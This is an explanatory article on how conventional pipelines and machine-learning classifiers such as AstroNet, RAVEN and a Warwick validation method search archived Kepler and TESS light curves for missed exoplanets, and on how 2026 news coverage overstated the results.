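# AI searches for planets missed in archived Kepler and TESS data

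## What was reported in May 2026, and the terms needed to judge it

An exoplanet is a planet that orbits a star other than the Sun. Astronomers have found about three quarters of the known exoplanets by the transit method. They record a star's brightness for weeks or years and look for the small, regular dips that a planet causes when it passes in front of the star. Two NASA space telescopes supplied most of the data. Kepler operated from 2009 to 2018. It observed one patch of sky for four years, then a series of other fields under the name K2. TESS, the Transiting Exoplanet Survey Satellite, launched in 2018 and surveys nearly the whole sky. Their public archives hold data on far more stars than people could inspect by eye, and astronomers have been using machine learning to search them for planets that earlier searches missed.

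In May 2026, news reports said that AI had found more than a hundred planets hidden in old NASA data, and some accounts of such finds named Kepler as the telescope. AI probably did not find that many missed planets in Kepler's archive that month. No paper from May 2026 with such a result has come to light, though one may exist. A real result of about that size dates from March and uses TESS data.

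That result comes from RAVEN, a program that searches light curves and assesses the signals it finds. A University of Warwick press release of 25 March 2026, *AI approach uncovers dozens of hidden planets in NASA’s TESS data*, reports 118 planets validated with RAVEN, meaning that a calculation found each was very probably a planet. The story circulated again on 3 May. Only 31 of the 118 were new detections, so the other 87 were presumably known signals that had not yet been confirmed or ruled out as planets. "Over a hundred hidden planets" therefore overstates even the TESS result.

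*The T16 Planet Hunt* (Roth, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) put a much larger number in the news in the same weeks. It lists 11,554 planet candidates, 10,091 of them new, from a search of the first year of TESS data that extended to unusually faint stars. The paper appeared in April, and press coverage followed on 1 May, including *10,091 New Exoplanet Candidates Found In Largest Single Discovery Yet* (Carpineti, 2026).

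One paper from May 2026 does apply AI to Kepler data. *DELOS* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a neural network that looks for shallow transits in Kepler light curves. The network picked out several dozen high-scoring signals, but the paper presents them only as a demonstration of the method and explicitly does not claim them as validated planet candidates.

The closest match in both telescope and number is an older catalogue. NASA's *Discovery Alert* describes its 172 previously unknown candidates, which a fully automated system found in data from Kepler's K2 years. These were candidates rather than confirmed planets, but a reader who half remembers "AI, Kepler, more than a hundred" may well be thinking of them.

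| Search | Date | Telescope | Count | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAVEN | 25 March 2026; publicised again 3 May | TESS | 118, of which 31 newly detected | Validated planets |
| T16 | April 2026; press coverage 1 May | TESS | 10,091 new, in a list of 11,554 | Candidates; one confirmed |
| DELOS | May 2026 | Kepler | Several dozen signals | Not claimed as candidates |
| K2 catalogue | Before 2026 | Kepler, as K2 | 172 new | Candidates |

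### How a TESS result becomes a Kepler result

The coverage makes it easy to confuse TESS with Kepler. Space.com's headline for the RAVEN story refers to *100 new alien worlds* and identifies the telescope only as a "NASA exoplanet-hunting spacecraft". The article's first sentence names TESS, but anyone who reads only the headline would probably guess Kepler. Warwick's release also mentions Kepler, once as a benchmark for how common planets are and once in the caption to a picture of Kepler-11, a star with six planets.

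A web page of 18 May, The Deep Rabbit Hole's *How Did AI Find 11,554 Hidden Exoplanets in One Telescope's Data?* (2026), opens by wrongly crediting Kepler with 11,554 candidates found through machine learning. That figure is T16's total, which comes entirely from TESS data: 10,091 new candidates, 411 stars that dimmed only once, and 1,052 candidates already known. The page then conflates this figure with 301 planets from ExoMiner, a neural network that did work on Kepler data. Those 301 planets are real, but they come from a separate, earlier project. NASA's *New Deep Learning Method Adds 301 Planets to Kepler’s Total Count* announced them when the tally of validated planets stood at 4,569, compared with more than 6,400 today.

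The Deep Rabbit Hole also describes the 11,554 candidates as additions to the catalogue of known worlds. This mistake is much more common than naming the wrong telescope. Understanding it requires knowing what the telescopes measure and how much work it takes to confirm that a planet caused a dip in a star's brightness.

### Transits, light curves and folding

A light curve is a record of a star's brightness over time. If a planet's orbit lies nearly edge-on to us, the planet crosses the face of the star once per orbit. The brightness drops, stays low for some hours and recovers, a dip called a transit.

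The depth of the dip follows from simple geometry. From far away the star is a disc of area π × (star radius)², and the planet blocks a smaller disc of area π × (planet radius)². The fraction of light lost is the ratio of the two areas, and π cancels:

transit depth = (planet radius / star radius)²

Jupiter's radius is about a tenth of the Sun's, so a distant observer would see Jupiter dim the Sun by about 1%. Earth's radius is about 1/109 of the Sun's, and squaring that ratio gives a dip of 0.0084%, or 84 parts per million, which is roughly 1/120 as deep as Jupiter's. Real dips differ slightly from the formula because a star's disc is brighter in the middle than at the edge. Because the depth depends on the ratio of the radii, a small planet is easier to find around a small star. Earth's dip would be four times as deep around a star half as wide as the Sun.

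Most planets never transit their stars as seen from Earth. For a circular orbit, the chance of a transit is roughly the star's radius divided by the orbit's radius, or about 1 in 215 for Earth and the Sun. Transits are less likely on wider orbits, and smaller planets block less light, so, as Roth and colleagues point out, the method favours hot Jupiters, large planets that orbit very close to their stars. Small planets on long orbits are the most likely to remain unnoticed in an archive.

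A single dip of 84 parts per million is usually lost in the random scatter of the measurements, but phase folding can reveal dips that repeat. A program cuts the light curve into pieces one trial period long and stacks them. If the trial period is right, the dips line up and reinforce one another, while the scatter partly averages out. Otherwise, the dips are spread across the stack and average out too. Nobody knows the period beforehand, so the program has to try many. Liu and colleagues try 58,400 for each star to cover only the periods between 100 and 150 days. They also group the 40,000 to 70,000 measurements in a typical Kepler light curve into 4,096 bins along the folded curve. Averaging *N* measurements cuts the random scatter by a factor of √*N*, so with 10 to 17 measurements in each bin, the scatter drops to between 24% and 32% of its original level.

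The same square root governs the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the combined dips relative to the scatter. In the simplest case, where the errors of different measurements are independent,

SNR = (transit depth / scatter of one measurement) × √(number of measurements taken during transits)

If Kepler observed an exact copy of Earth and the Sun, a transit straight across the middle of the star would last about 13 hours. Kepler recorded most stars every half hour, so each transit would have about 26 measurements, and the four transits in four years would have 104. If single measurements scatter by 100 parts per million, the planet's dip of 84 parts per million has an SNR of 0.84 × √26, or about 4.3, in one transit and about 8.6 in four folded together. If the star is twice as noisy, the four together reach only about 4.3. In an archive of more than 150,000 stars, each tried at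 tens of thousands of periods, chance alone will produce many dips that strong.

Folding also requires repeated transits, and with only one or two the period can be uncertain. *Exploring Long-period Architectures*, a search of Kepler data published in August 2026, reports four new candidates. One of them, Kepler 199.03, shows two transits 1,010 days apart with a large gap in the data between them. The planet may take 1,010 days to orbit, or it may take 505 and have transited during the gap. Two others, Kepler 1897.02 and Kepler 1811.02, have a single transit each, so their periods are unknown, although Kepler's observing dates rule out some values. The total of four helps put the May headlines in perspective, because it shows that recent work by people and software on Kepler's main archive can be worth a paper even if it produces only a handful of new candidates.

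### From a dip to a planet

When a search program finds a periodic dip above a set strength, which Kepler's scientists call a threshold-crossing event, it passes the star on for further checking, called vetting. Vetting has to rule out two kinds of signal that can be mistaken for a planet.

A false alarm is an apparent dip caused by noise or the instrument rather than anything in the sky. For instance, during the observations that Roth and colleagues used, TESS had to reset its steering wheels every two and a half days, which briefly disturbed its pointing each time. These disturbances can leave marks in a light curve that look like transits.

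A false positive is a real dip in brightness that wasn't caused by a planet. The usual cause is a pair of stars that eclipse each other. Two stars should produce a much deeper dip than a planet, but light from a brighter neighbour often mixes with theirs and makes the dip shallower. Each TESS pixel is about 21 arcseconds across, wide enough to include several stars. If an eclipsing pair supplies 2% of the measured light and loses half its brightness during an eclipse, the total falls by 1%, about as much as Jupiter would dim the Sun by passing in front of it.

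Much of the AI in these searches is used for vetting. A classifier is a program trained on a large set of examples labelled with the right answer. One early neural network, described in Science News, was trained on more than 10,000 Kepler signals that people had labelled as planet or not. During training, the program repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers so that its answers better match the labels. Afterwards, it can score signals that were not in the training set.

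A signal that passes vetting becomes a candidate, but nobody has yet shown that it is a planet. How many candidates turn out to be planets depends heavily on how strict the vetting was and how faint the stars are.

One way to go further is statistical validation. Astronomers list the things that could have caused the dip: a planet, an eclipsing pair, an eclipsing pair behind the target star, and so on. They give each explanation a weight, which is how common that kind of object is multiplied by how well it reproduces the observed dip. Then

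probability of a planet = weight of the planet explanation / sum of the weights of all explanations

If the result exceeds a set limit, usually 99%, the candidate counts as a validated planet. In May 2016, NASA announced 1,284 Kepler planets validated this way, from an analysis of 4,302 candidates. The analysis also validated 984 planets that astronomers had already verified by other means. Another 1,327 candidates were more likely than not to be planets but fell short of 99%, and the remaining 707 were more likely to be something else.

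A limit of 99% allows for some mistakes. If every planet sat exactly at the limit, the expected number of false ones would be about one among RAVEN's 118 and about thirteen among the 1,284. Most validated planets score well above the limit, so the expected number is lower if the calculation is sound. However, the calculation covers only the explanations that someone included in it. A later study that looked more closely at false alarms from the instrument found that Kepler-186f, one of the best-known validated planets, no longer reached 99%. A classifier's score is also not automatically a probability of this kind. Liu and colleagues warn that theirs, which runs from 0 to 1, serves mainly to rank trial periods.

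Strictly speaking, a confirmed planet has independent evidence behind it, usually a measurement of its mass. An orbiting planet pulls its star to and fro, which shifts the star's spectral lines slightly towards the blue and then the red. Astronomers work out the planet's mass from the size of this shift. Transit depth gives only a radius, so it can't distinguish a Jupiter-sized planet from one of the smallest stars, which are about as wide but weigh far more. Roth and colleagues used one of the 6.5-metre Magellan telescopes in Chile to make such mass measurements for one of their new candidates, around the star TIC 183374187, and found that it was a hot Jupiter. They acknowledge that following up large numbers of very faint stars will be hard.

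### What NASA's count includes

News reports mostly take their totals from the NASA Exoplanet Archive. According to the archive's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it lists every planet it adds as confirmed and has no separate category for validated planets. If its composite table gives a calculated mass for a planet instead of a measured one, the planet is typically a validated one. A headline that describes planets from a statistical search such as ExoMiner's as "confirmed" therefore agrees with NASA's catalogue, but it doesn't mean that anyone has measured their masses.

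The archive also relabels planets as false positives and removes them from the main tables, but only if a published paper refutes them. According to the NASA Exoplanet Archive's *Targets Excluded from the Archive*, a Kepler working group judged Kepler-468 b and Kepler-1415 b to be false positives. Both are still listed as confirmed because no peer-reviewed refutation has appeared.

Under those rules, the NASA Exoplanet Archive had 6,366 confirmed planets on 11 September 2026, including 936 from TESS. In October, *(More Than) One Thousand TESS Planets!*, a notice from IPAC, the Caltech centre that runs the archive, reported that a batch of 70 planets had brought the total to 6,445 and the TESS count to more than 1,000. The latest total is 6,470, after the archive added six more planets on 12 November, according to *ناسا تضيف ستة كواكب إلى أرشيفها بينها عملاقان يدوران حول نجم واحد* (2026) from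 the Moroccan news site Akhbarona.

RAVEN's 118 planets are less than 2% of that total. T16's 10,091 new candidates are more than the total, but Roth and colleagues had confirmed one of them.

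## How Kepler's data were searched and why planets were missed

NASA's software had searched Kepler's archive several times before astronomers applied neural networks to it. The Kepler team used a pipeline, a series of programs that each process the output of the previous one, and improved it between searches. The last search covered all four years of data from the original field and led to the mission's final catalogue in 2017.

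### From pixels to candidates

Kepler recorded the brightness of a small patch of pixels around each target star. *Detection of Potential Transit Signals in 17 Quarters of Kepler Data* (Twicken, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) describes how the pipeline turned these measurements into a list of possible planets. The pipeline first corrected for known quirks of the detector and removed the effects of cosmic rays. It then added up the pixels that best captured the star's light to produce a raw light curve.

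Raw light curves contain many changes unrelated to the star. For example, Kepler's focus shifted with temperature, and its pointing wandered slightly. These problems affected many light curves at once, so the software identified patterns shared by stars on the same detector and subtracted them.

The search program then removed steady pulsations and evened out the remaining noise. It tried many periods for each star, looking for dips lasting 1.5 to 15 hours. To count as a detection, a signal needed at least three transits and a signal-to-noise ratio above 7.1.

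The figure of 7.1 comes from the size of the search. Trying all the periods, starting times and durations on 200,000 stars amounts to about a trillion independent tests. If the noise follows a bell curve, chance alone produces a value above 7.1 about six times in ten trillion tests, so the whole search should give about one false alarm.

Real noise was much more erratic, and a third of the stars produced a signal above 7.1. The program applied further tests, such as whether each dip contributed as much as expected to the total, which eliminated most of these stars. For each remaining star, it masked the dips it had found and searched again, up to ten signals per star.

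| Stage of the final search | Number |
|---|---|
| Stars searched | 198,709 |
| Stars with a signal above 7.1 | 68,004 |
| Stars left after the consistency tests | 17,230 |
| Signals from those stars, including repeat searches | 34,032 |
| Signals kept as Kepler Objects of Interest | 8,054 |
| Planet candidates | 4,034 |
| Candidates not in earlier catalogues | 219 |

A large share of the 34,032 signals were false alarms, as the team expected. Other astronomers had encouraged the team to prioritise sensitivity to small planets on long orbits, even if that meant more false alarms.

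A program called the Robovetter sorted the list using a flowchart of yes-or-no tests, in which a single failure is usually enough to reject a signal (Thompson, Coughlin and colleagues, 2017, *Planetary Candidates Observed by Kepler. VIII*). Some tests look for signs of a pair of stars, such as every second dip being deeper than the others or the folded dip being V-shaped. Others check whether the dimming comes from a different star nearby. A third set looks for noise, partly by examining each transit separately and discarding any that resemble known faults. The signal fails if fewer than three good transits remain or if their SNR falls below 7.1.

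In Kepler's early years, individual scientists and later whole teams judged the signals by eye. By the final catalogue, the Robovetter software made nearly all of these decisions, applying the same published rules to every signal. Thompson's team still adjusted the software's limits by hand, using known planets and known false positives as a guide, and manually removed a few duplicate signals.

### Why an Earth twin falls short

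Kepler's scientists usually measured a star's noise over several hours, roughly the length of a transit, instead of for a single measurement. The SNR formula then becomes

SNR = (transit depth / noise over one transit) × √(number of transits)

Kepler's designers planned for a noise level of 20 parts per million in a typical Sun-like star of 12th magnitude, which is a few hundred times too faint to see with the naked eye. For an exact copy of Earth, with its dip of 84 parts per million, four transits in four years would give an SNR of

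(84 / 20) × √4 = 8.4

which is comfortably above the threshold. But the noise turned out to be about 30 parts per million, according to *Kepler Mission Stellar and Instrument Noise Properties* (2011), and *Kepler Mission Stellar and Instrument Noise Properties Revisited* (2015) gives the same figure. The result is then

(84 / 30) × √4 = 5.6

and the planet goes undetected. It would need seven transits to pass 7.1, which takes more than six years. NASA did approve four extra years of observation, enough for eight transits and an SNR of 7.9. However, the second of Kepler's four reaction wheels failed in May 2013, and without three working wheels the telescope could no longer point steadily at its original field.

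These noise figures are for 6.5 hours, half the length of an Earth twin's transit across the middle of the star. If the noise were purely random, averaging over the full 13 hours would reduce it from 30 to about 21 parts per million and raise the SNR from 5.6 to 7.9. Real stars also vary slowly, and averaging reduces that variation less than it reduces random noise. The SNR of an Earth twin on a central path would therefore probably be between 5.6 and 7.9, near or below the threshold.

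Most of the extra noise came from the stars themselves. The designers had assumed that Sun-like stars would usually be as steady as the Sun, but the Sun turned out to be among the quietest third of them. Many of Kepler's stars also gave noisier measurements than the example. The median noise over six hours was 71 parts per million across all of Kepler's 12th-magnitude targets, including giant stars, and most of the planets it found orbit stars fainter than 14th magnitude.

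### Other ways to lose a planet

Some planets had deep enough transits but too few of them. Kepler watched its field for 1,420 days, so a planet could show three transits only if its period was 710 days or less. Even a planet with a 600-day period would show a third transit only if its first came within 220 days of the start, a chance of about 37%. The three-transit requirement also excluded the candidates with one or two transits that other astronomers reported in August 2026.

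Gaps in the data also made planets harder to find. One detector module failed in January 2010. Because Kepler rolled by a quarter turn every three months, roughly 35,000 stars fell on the dead module for three months of each year. A planet orbiting one of these stars with a period close to a year could have made most of its transits during those months.

The Robovetter also rejected real planets. Thompson's team compared its decisions with 2,279 planets already listed as confirmed and found that it had rejected 44 of them. One was Kepler-10b, a well-established rocky planet that orbits its star in less than a day. An earlier step, meant to remove pulsations, had distorted its transits, so they failed the Robovetter's test for transit shape. A few of the 44 may not be planets. Kepler-1507b, for example, had only been validated statistically, and a new test suggests that its signal comes from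 another source.

The pipeline never searched some stars. The team deliberately left out 975 pairs of stars that orbit each other so closely that their eclipses would disrupt the search, and left out another 89 targets by mistake. Kepler's pixels also captured neighbouring stars that were never on its target list, and some later searches have examined them. Planets that orbit two stars transit at irregular intervals, so none of the confirmed ones made it into the catalogue, even though the pipeline searched some of their stars.

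Finally, many possible planets were in the catalogue but had not been confirmed or ruled out. Of the 4,034 candidates, about 2,235 were already confirmed and 106 were known false positives, which leaves roughly 1,700. Most candidates are too small, or orbit stars too faint, for their masses to be measured. The software found these signals years ago, but when a neural network used for vetting later helps to validate one, a headline may still call it a discovery.

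### Completeness and reliability

Completeness and reliability measure how well a search worked. Completeness is the share of the real transiting planets in the data that reach the catalogue, and reliability is the share of the catalogue's candidates that are real. The Kepler team measured reliability only against noise and instrument faults, so the true figure could be lower if some candidates are eclipsing stars.

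Nobody knows how many real planets the data contain, so Christiansen, Clarke and colleagues (2020) tested the pipeline with artificial ones. For *Measuring Transit Signal Recovery in the Kepler Pipeline IV*, they added simulated transits to the pixels of 146,295 stars and ran the search as usual. The pipeline recovered 45,281 of these signals. Many were deliberately too weak to detect, because the team wanted to see where detection begins to fail. For strong signals with at least four transits, the pipeline found 95% to 96% at most periods up to 300 days and 87% to 91% at the longest periods.

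A planet's chance of detection rises gradually as its expected SNR passes the threshold. Christiansen's team fitted a curve to the results for stars with well-behaved noise and periods under 350 days. On that curve, the chance is about 2% at an SNR of 5.6, 20% at the threshold of 7.1, and 53% at 8.4, the value for an Earth twin at the planned noise level. One reason the chances are so low is that the trial periods and durations never match a planet's exactly, which typically weakens the signal by about 5%.

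A planet that the search found still had to pass the Robovetter, which accepted 85% of the simulated planets that the search had found. Most of the rejections came from its tests for noise, which rejected about 12% of those simulated planets.

To measure reliability, the team needed light curves with realistic noise but no planets. They made some by turning the real light curves upside down, so that transits became bumps, which the search ignores. They made others by changing the order of the years, which breaks up the regular spacing of real transits. Almost anything the pipeline detected in these altered data was a false alarm. After the team removed some unsuitable cases, 28,735 false alarms remained, and the Robovetter rejected 99.6% of them.

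Even so, a small leak matters if false alarms greatly outnumber planets. Thompson and colleagues estimate reliability as

reliability = 1 − (rejected signals / candidates) × (1 − *E*) / *E*

where *E* is the share of false alarms that the Robovetter catches. For weak signals with long periods, meaning an SNR below 10 and a period over 200 days, *E* is still 98.8%. But the Robovetter rejected about fifty of these signals for each one it accepted. The formula then gives 1 − 50 × 0.012, or about 0.4. The published figure is 37%, so about six in ten of these candidates are probably noise. For the catalogue as a whole, reliability is 97%.

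The 37% figure is uncertain. The team got 24% using only the inverted light curves and 51% using only the reordered ones. The true figure is probably in between, since each method reproduces some kinds of fault better than others.

Long-period signals are unreliable partly because of a flaw in Kepler's electronics, which added ripples to the signal from some detectors. Engineers discovered it before launch but judged a repair too risky and expensive. The ripples changed with temperature, which varied over the telescope's 372-day orbit around the Sun. This produced many false signals with periods of about a year, close to the period of a planet like Earth. Cosmic rays also caused false signals by suddenly reducing the sensitivity of individual pixels. By chance, several of these drops could be spaced like the repeated transits of a planet.

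### The case for a better catalogue

Kepler's main goal was to measure how common rocky planets are in the habitable zones of Sun-like stars, the range of distances at which a planet could have liquid water on its surface. Astronomers write this rate as η⊕. *Why Estimating η⊕ is Difficult* (Bryson, Kunimoto and colleagues, 2025) examines why published estimates of it differ by more than a factor of ten.

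Some of the disagreement comes from different definitions of "rocky" and "habitable", but the estimates also depend on a handful of doubtful candidates. The estimated rate fell by half when Bryson's team removed a single candidate at the edge of the data, and to a third when they removed two. An earlier study compared four versions of the catalogue, made from the same observations with stricter or looser vetting. The resulting rates differed by up to a factor of 4.5, or 1.6 after a correction for reliability.

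Bryson and colleagues therefore argue for searching Kepler's data again and building a more complete and reliable catalogue. They think the Robovetter almost certainly rejected real planets in this range, because it had to be strict to filter out so many false alarms. A search that produced fewer false alarms would allow less strict vetting. They also point to a newer way of extracting brightness from the pixels, which improves precision by about 20% for most stars between 14th and 16th magnitude. Work on reprocessing the data is under way.

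They are more doubtful about machine learning. Classifiers usually learn from lists of known signals, and most of the planets on those lists have short periods. The noise at long periods is very different, so a network may have been trained on few examples of the planets or faults that matter most. They call detecting long-period planets with machine learning "an open, unsolved research area". Their doubt rests on the training data and on what has been demonstrated so far, so a network that recovered enough simulated long-period planets with few false alarms would answer much of it.

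A better catalogue wouldn't by itself settle the rate of habitable-zone planets. Around stars hotter than the Sun, planets in parts of the habitable zone have orbital periods longer than 710 days, so Kepler's data can't contain three transits of them, however good the search software is.

### A statistical search at the detection limit

*Exoplanet transit search at the detection limit* (Robnik, Seljak and colleagues, 2026) describes a new search for weak signals that uses explicit statistical models instead of a neural network. Its co-authors Jon Jenkins and Steve Bryson also worked on Kepler's official search and catalogue.

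One example is KOI (Kepler Object of Interest) 7894.01, a candidate with five transits. The transits look like a planet's when folded together, but viewed individually, the second is a sudden jump in brightness and the fourth a sudden drop, which combine into a dip. Even if the Robovetter had discarded both, the remaining three would have been enough to satisfy its rule.

Before the search, the new program compares the light curve with templates of common faults, such as an abrupt step or a sudden drop followed by a slow recovery, and masks any strong match. After the search, it checks the individual transits of each signal. It treats a transit as suspect if a fault fits it much better than a planet does, or if it lies next to a large gap in the data. The program rejects a signal if suspect transits contribute more than half of the square of its SNR, or if the contributions of its transits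 are too uneven.

The program ranks the signals by a quantity related to the Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit models with and without a planet and accounts for how plausible that planet would be. For example, the period and the star's density indicate roughly how long a transit should last, so a dip of the wrong length makes a planet less plausible. The method also accounts for longer periods having more possible starting times, and so more chances for noise to look like a planet.

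Robnik's team tested the program on 5,000 Kepler stars, adding simulated planets about twice as wide as Earth with periods of 200 to 500 days. They set the threshold so that 1% of stars would give a false alarm. Masking faults before the search increased the share of planets recovered by a factor of 70 compared with the same program without masking. The check on individual transits added 17%, the test for uneven contributions 52% and the Bayes factor 7%. The official pipeline had its own defences against faults, so the factor of 70 doesn't mean that Kepler's archive holds 70 times as many planets as the team found.

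The researchers then ran the program on 2,974 stars with known planets or candidates, withholding information about one planet or candidate per star. It found every confirmed planet, although a few then failed the test for uneven contributions, apparently because the gravity of other planets had shifted their transits. It missed most of the unconfirmed candidates with weak signals and long periods.

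Five of the 44 small candidates in or near the habitable zone were lost, including KOI 7894.01. Four of the five have apparent faults in their individual transits, though the automatic check missed two of these cases and the researchers found them by eye. The fifth, KOI 7915.01, has no obvious fault, but the program estimates that noise alone would produce a signal as strong about 89% of the time.

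Robnik and colleagues report no new planets. They have so far used the program to re-examine stars with known candidates, so it is not yet known whether it can find planets that the official search missed.

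## Neural networks that judge signals already detected: AstroNet, Warwick's 2020 system and ExoMiner

The best-known neural networks applied to Kepler's archive only score periodic dips that a conventional program has already found, rating how closely each one resembles a planet. The Robovetter does the same job, but the networks learn their rules from labelled examples. Most of the planets these systems have added were therefore already on a list of signals awaiting a decision.

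### How a convolutional network reads a light curve

*Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning* (Shallue and Vanderburg, 2017) described the network now known as AstroNet, whose approach later systems followed. Christopher Shallue worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and Andrew Vanderburg was an astronomer at the University of Texas.

For each signal, a program folds the star's light curve at the period the search found and prepares two views. One covers the whole orbit in 2,001 bins. The other is a close-up of the dip in 201 bins, extending four transit durations to either side.

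In the full-orbit view, an Earth twin's 13-hour transit would fill only about three of the 2,001 bins, too few to show its shape. In the close-up, a transit fills about 25 bins whatever its period, but most of the orbit is left out, including any second, shallower dip that might reveal two stars eclipsing each other in turn. The program also rescales both views so that the lowest point is always −1, which makes shapes easier to compare but removes the dip's depth.

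The convolutional part of the network slides filters along each view. A filter is a short row of numbers. At each position, the network multiplies these numbers by the brightness values beneath them and adds up the results. Take a simplified dip, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1, 0, 0, and the filter 1, 0, −1. The first three values give

(1 × 0) + (0 × 0) + (−1 × −1) = 1

Moving the filter along one step at a time produces the values 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, which are positive where the star fades and negative where it brightens again. The network then replaces negative values with zero, so this filter marks only the fading.

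Each layer has many filters. Between groups of layers, the network keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, so that a pattern's exact position matters less. Later filters work on the output of earlier ones and can respond to larger patterns, such as the flat bottom of a planet's transit or the V shape typical of two stars. The last layers combine the results from both views into one number, *x*, and convert it to a score between 0 and 1:

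score = 1 / (1 + e^−*x*)

An *x* of 0 gives 0.5, and an *x* of 3 gives about 0.95.

The numbers in the filters start random. Training adjusts them to reduce a penalty averaged over the labelled examples. For a signal labelled as a planet, the penalty is −ln(score), so a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of 0.11 and a score of 0.1 gives 2.30. For any other signal, the penalty is −ln(1 − score). Wrong scores near 0 or 1 therefore get the largest penalties. Shallue and Vanderburg trained ten copies of the network from different random starting points and averaged their scores.

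### AstroNet and the eighth planet of Kepler-90

The training labels came from an older Kepler list of 15,737 signals, which people had judged using various tests. The list had 3,600 planets and planet candidates, 9,596 false positives and 2,541 false alarms. Shallue and Vanderburg set aside a tenth of the signals for the final test, and AstroNet classified 96.0% of these correctly.

For comparison, calling every signal "not a planet" would have been right about 77% of the time, and a much simpler model with no filters reached 91.7% from the same two views. The Robovetter was right on 97.4% of the same signals, but AstroNet was better at ranking them. Given a random planet and a random non-planet from the test set, AstroNet scored the planet higher 98.8% of the time, compared with 97.4% for the Robovetter.

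Shallue and Vanderburg also covered up parts of the light curve to see which affected the score. The score fell to zero when they hid a planet's transit, but rose when they hid the second dip of an eclipsing pair of stars. The rise suggests that the network had learned one of the tests that human experts use.

It had not picked up enough of them, however. The Kepler team had made sets of simulated signals to test its own software, and Shallue and Vanderburg tried AstroNet on the ones that Kepler's pipeline had detected:

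| Simulated signal | Accepted by AstroNet | Accepted by the Robovetter |
|---|---|---|
| Planets | 81.2% | 85.2% |
| Dips coming from a different star nearby | 90.2% | 46.6% |
| Eclipsing pairs of stars | 65.2% | 37.4% |
| Noise in upside-down light curves | 3.2% | 0.5% |

AstroNet did worse than the Robovetter on all four. It had no information about where in the image the dimming occurred, so it could hardly reject dips from neighbouring stars. Shallue and Vanderburg concluded that it wasn't ready to classify signals without human supervision, but that it could usefully rank a long list of them.

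They tested this on 670 stars that already had at least two known planets or candidates. Planets in the same system tend to orbit in nearly the same plane, so if two of them transit, others probably do too. After removing the known transits, Vanderburg's search program looked for new dips with a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 5 instead of the usual 7.1. Search programs sometimes underestimate a signal's strength, so the lower limit gave planets with a true ratio slightly above 7.1 a better chance of being detected.

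It also let in a lot of noise. The search returned 513 new signals, nearly one per star. AstroNet scored 30 of them above 0.5, nine above 0.8 and four above 0.9. Two of the top nine came from known objects. One was a known candidate at half its listed period, and the other was probably left over from a planet whose signal the program had not completely removed.

The researchers examined the top four signals in detail. They set aside the one at Kepler-534 because a faint companion star might have caused it. They also declined to validate the one at Kepler-647 because its dips seemed to grow deeper during the mission, which can happen when light from another star leaks along the detector.

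The researchers ran the two remaining signals through vespa, a validation program that estimates how likely a signal is to come from various arrangements of eclipsing stars rather than a planet. It gave a false positive probability of about 0.5% for the signal at Kepler-90 and 0.2% for the one at Kepler-80. Both stars already had several known planets, and an earlier study had estimated that candidates in such systems are about 50 times more likely to be real than average. Accounting for this lowered both probabilities to below 0.01%.

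Kepler-90i is about 1.3 times as wide as Earth and orbits every 14.4 days. It was the eighth planet found around Kepler-90, giving that star as many known planets as the Sun. The evidence is stronger for Kepler-80g, which is about 1.1 times as wide as Earth. The orbital periods of four other planets in its system are linked by simple ratios, and extending the pattern outwards gives six possible periods for another planet, one of which is 14.64671 days. The measured period is 14.64558 days, less than 100 seconds shorter. Having six possible periods makes a chance match more likely, but a match to one part in 10,000 is still unlikely to be a coincidence.

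Earlier searches had missed these two planets. The new search found them because it used a lower threshold, and the network made the resulting list manageable. People could have read 513 reports, but the same search of Kepler's whole archive would have produced far too many to read.

*Identifying Exoplanets with Deep Learning II* (2019) describes a version of AstroNet for K2, Kepler's second mission, and reports two new super-Earths (planets somewhat larger than Earth) from K2 data. Other astronomers adapted AstroNet to help choose candidates from TESS images.

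### Warwick's method for turning a score into a probability

AstroNet only ranked its signals, and vespa validated the planets. By 2020, about 30% of all known exoplanets depended on vespa for their validation, so a flaw in it could have affected much of the catalogue. Armstrong, Gamper and Damoulas therefore developed a second validation method at the University of Warwick, described in *Exoplanet Validation with Machine Learning* (2020).

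Their main model was a Gaussian process classifier rather than a convolutional network. The more closely a new signal resembles a labelled example, the more that example influences the signal's score. The inputs were 38 measurements, such as the size of the planet and the strength of any second dip, and a 201-bin close-up of the transit. The team ran three other models as a check, two built from many decision trees and one small neural network.

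Validation requires scores that work as probabilities, so about 99 in 100 signals with a score of 0.99 should be planets. The Gaussian process produces probabilities by design, but the other three models' scores needed correcting. Checking a rate to within 1% takes about 10,000 examples, because the random error in a count of *N* is roughly √*N*. The training set had only 2,274 planets, so the researchers made 10,000 artificial planets by blending the measurements of similar real ones, and did the same for false positives.

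They then combined each score with prior probabilities, which express how common each explanation is before anyone looks at the signal:

probability of a planet = (*s* × *P*) / (*s* × *P* + (1 − *s*) × *F*)

Here *s* is the score, *P* is the chance that a star has a transiting planet Kepler could detect, and *F* is the combined chance of the false explanations. If the dip definitely comes from the target star, *P* is 0.0308. *F* is about 0.0155, made up of:

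- 0.0048 for an eclipsing pair
- 0.0023 for an eclipsing pair orbiting a third star
- 0.0083 for a planet crossing a companion star
- 0.00005 for an instrument fault

A score of 0.99 then gives a probability of 99.5%, enough for validation.

The dip's location can change the result. Suppose the images show a 50% chance that the dip comes from a known neighbouring star. *P* then halves to 0.0154, and *F* rises to about 0.0267 because a planet orbiting the neighbour also counts as a false positive. The same score of 0.99 now gives only 98.3%, so the candidate fails.

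The formula treats the score as depending only on the signal, but the training set could also affect it, because false positives outnumbered planets there by more than two to one. The team accepted this imbalance because any resulting bias would make the system less likely to classify a signal as a planet.

Armstrong and colleagues also set conditions outside the formula. All four models had to give a probability above 99%, and the signal-to-noise ratio had to exceed 10.5, since instrument faults are a serious risk below that. The star could not be a giant or have a newly discovered neighbour bright enough to cause the dip, and the signal had to be similar enough to the training examples. Of the candidates that nobody had yet validated, 83 passed. The team then ran vespa on those and validated only the 50 on which both methods agreed.

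The 33 disagreements were part of a wider mismatch between the two methods. The Gaussian process and vespa gave the same result for only 73% of Kepler's catalogued signals, even on whether a planet was more likely than not. In 399 cases, vespa gave a false positive a probability below 1% while the Gaussian process gave a planet a probability below 1%. The Kepler catalogue listed 375 of these as false positives, which favours the Warwick method, although its models were trained on the same catalogue. Armstrong's team advised against validating planets with either method alone.

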